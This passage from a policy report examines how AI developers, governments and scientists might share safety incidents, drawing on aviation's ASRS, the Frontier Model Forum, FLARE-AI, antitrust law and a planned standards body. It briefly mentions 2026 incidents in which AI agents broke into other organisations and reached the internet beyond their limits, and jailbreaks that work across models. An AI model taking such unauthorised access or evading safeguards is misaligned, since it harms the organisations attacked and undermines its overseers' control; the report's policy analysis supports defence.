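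Trout and colleagues want the US government to create a similar voluntary, anonymised database for AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They would combine it with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a shared database run by insurers. Insurers could make good go-betweens, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk, whichever company's model is involved. (Several of the report's contributors work for insurers, which would gain from a larger market in AI insurance.)

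The aviation model's anonymity will be hard to copy. A pilot who reports to ASRS is one of hundreds of thousands, but a developer in a pool of five is much easier to identify. Each member can rule itself out, so a random guess about the author would be right a quarter of the time. A report that mentions tens of thousands of agents sharing a piece of internal software would narrow the possibilities further. Removing those details would protect the author but make the report harder for competitors to verify.

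The FAA could also waive penalties for pilots who filed reports, whereas American AI developers face few penalties that a regulator could waive. ASRS mostly protects individuals rather than airlines, so the closest equivalent might be a channel for employees of AI developers, who may know of near misses that their companies would rather not publish.

### What AI developers share now

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. According to Anthropic's announcement, its aims included identifying best practices and sharing knowledge with "policymakers, academics, civil society and others". In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had also signed an agreement to share information with one another about flaws in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

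There is little public evidence of what the agreement has achieved. The Forum does not appear to have published a count of the warnings exchanged, or a case in which a member fixed a safety problem because of one. It is unclear whether Anthropic used this agreement when it privately shared its evidence about the 2025 espionage campaign. Such a channel is secret partly because companies may share more when they know that outsiders won't see it, but the secrecy also means that outsiders can't tell how much the channel is used.

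Outside researchers have more trouble reaching several developers at once. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine of the experts worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They found limited sharing of flaws, "especially between AI developers", and reported that organisations do not by default pass on the reports they receive.

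This causes most trouble with jailbreaks that work on many companies' models, because the person who finds one has to report it to each company separately. Researchers repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to send such flaws. Eight of the 12 systems provided for some coordination with other organisations, including those of Anthropic and Google and one of OpenAI's two, but evidently this doesn't make sharing routine. Longpre and colleagues studied forms and policies and talked to experts, so they could have missed private exchanges between companies.

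They also built a free reporting system, FLARE-AI, to remedy this. It lets a researcher send one report of a flaw to several developers, security organisations and databases. The report has six required fields, whereas reporting a security flaw separately to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI means filling in 17 or 18. The system might also reduce source effects, though nobody has tested this. If OpenAI and Anthropic receive the same report from the same outsider on the same day, neither has to learn about the flaw from the other.

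*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, and on a workshop that refined the results. It ranks information and incident sharing second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, the company that built the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations. They disclose that several of the recommendations could bring Irregular business, but the ones they name concern testing, auditing, standards and public investment, not sharing.

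### Antitrust law, lawsuits and secrets

Competitors who discuss their plans risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrict competition. Amodei has said the US government would need to grant a narrow waiver before companies could discuss pacing AI development together.

American officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's review of the legal position. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, former officials who had been tough on technology companies, also thought existing law was enough. Kanter said that legitimate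 collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement by both agencies that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Reports of jailbreaks, incidents and defences resemble these exchanges. Mondaq considers discussions of capabilities, release dates, training budgets and the pace of development more likely to raise such concerns, because companies compete on them. Some safety findings fall into both groups. A private warning that an unreleased model can break into well-protected systems would help competitors prepare, but would also show them how far ahead the company is.

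Officials' assurances do not stop private lawsuits. One suit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The newsletter suggests that a clause in the accord committing the companies to regular meetings to set standards might serve as the waiver Amodei wanted. That seems optimistic, since the accord is voluntary and, as Mondaq explains, even formal guidance from the antitrust agencies cannot create an exemption, though it may persuade a court.

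Incident reports carry the same legal risk as a rival's warning, since people harmed by a model could use either in court. ASRS dealt with a similar fear by limiting what the regulator could do with a pilot's report. But a neutral body can't promise that courts won't demand its files, so legislators would have to provide that protection.

Trade secrets are another obstacle to sharing, but a neutral body can help by holding the full record and sending out only the lesson. Competitors would then have to trust its summary.

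### Reporting rules that don't pass lessons on

Governments could require developers to report incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, argues that existing rules do this badly. The public learned of that year's break-ins from the developers, their victims, independent researchers and government testers, even though California and the European Union already had reporting requirements.

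Californian officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for a compulsory report. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry, so a developer can comply fully without its competitors learning anything. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act may give regulators enough power, but that would not address GovAI's complaint about lessons reaching other companies.

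GovAI makes seven recommendations:

1. Require reports of near misses as well as incidents.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent's actions to the agent responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out "safe harbor" arrangements that reward early and candid reports.
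7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

If Anthropic had received a near-miss report in late May 2026 that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet, it might have found its own incidents weeks sooner. But OpenAI did not treat this as a reason to stop its agents, so it may not have recognised it as a near miss to report.

The sixth recommendation is the most similar to ASRS. It would make the others easier to enforce, because regulators can't easily discover a failure in a company's internal tests unless someone tells them. But a safe harbour that excused negligence would weaken the incentive to prevent failures, which is why the aviation version excludes deliberate violations and accidents.

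### A standards body planned by three competitors

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported nine days later that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

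The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies based it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The three had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. 李, in a Chinese account of The Information's report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

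The planned body would set rules for how developers report safety incidents, support outside testing of models before release, and accredit auditors. It would also define what companies must do to fulfil their earlier voluntary promises. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the US government's testers. Its enforcement powers were also unclear.

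It is not clear whether the body has started work. An Axios article from early December, reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), listed the White House accord among the steps taken since September but did not mention the body. The omission is weak evidence that work has not started, since a short article can leave things out.

The plan may suffer from the source effects that a neutral body is supposed to remove, because companies outside the founding group could see its standards as the work of three competitors. 李 reports a fear that the plan might become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open models, who could struggle to take part in writing the standards. Meta and many of these developers were not expected to face evaluation at first, but if their models became capable enough, they could be evaluated later and might have to meet rules their rivals had written.

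Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the laws Amodei has proposed "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. The body could still pass on accurate incident reports even if both men are right about the founders' incentives, but those reports would do less good if the companies most suspicious of the founders ignored them.

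The founders could reduce this suspicion by giving outsiders seats on the board or votes on the standards. They were considering somewhat independent advisers, including METR's founder, Beth Barnes, but had not approached everyone on their list. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a different doubt, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating another institution. The Forum already shared several of the group's aims and three of its companies.

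### Proposals from governments and scientists

Governments have proposed channels that the largest developers would not run. At an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a small pilot. Interested countries would agree on categories of incident and then work out how to exchange reports securely. Wong cited aviation's practice of studying near misses, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. There is no sign yet that the pilot has begun.

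Wong also pointed out that most information about frontier models' safety comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models see failures too. A bank that reports a misbehaving agent isn't competing with the agent's developer, so other developers would have less reason to suspect the bank's motives. But the bank would usually know less about the cause and might blame the model for a mistake in its own set-up.

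On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set standards for containing models with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They think the registry should eventually be public. Keeping it private at first would give other developers time to fix a shared weakness before attackers read about it.

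BetaKit reports that six countries, including Canada and France, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security of November 2026, along with ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and disclose their models' capabilities and risks. The call is vague about how this would work, and it is not clear how anyone would enforce it. The American and Chinese governments had not signed, and neither had Google or Meta. A warning shared only among signatories would therefore not reach Google or Meta, which were among the companies that had break-ins of their own to report in 2026.
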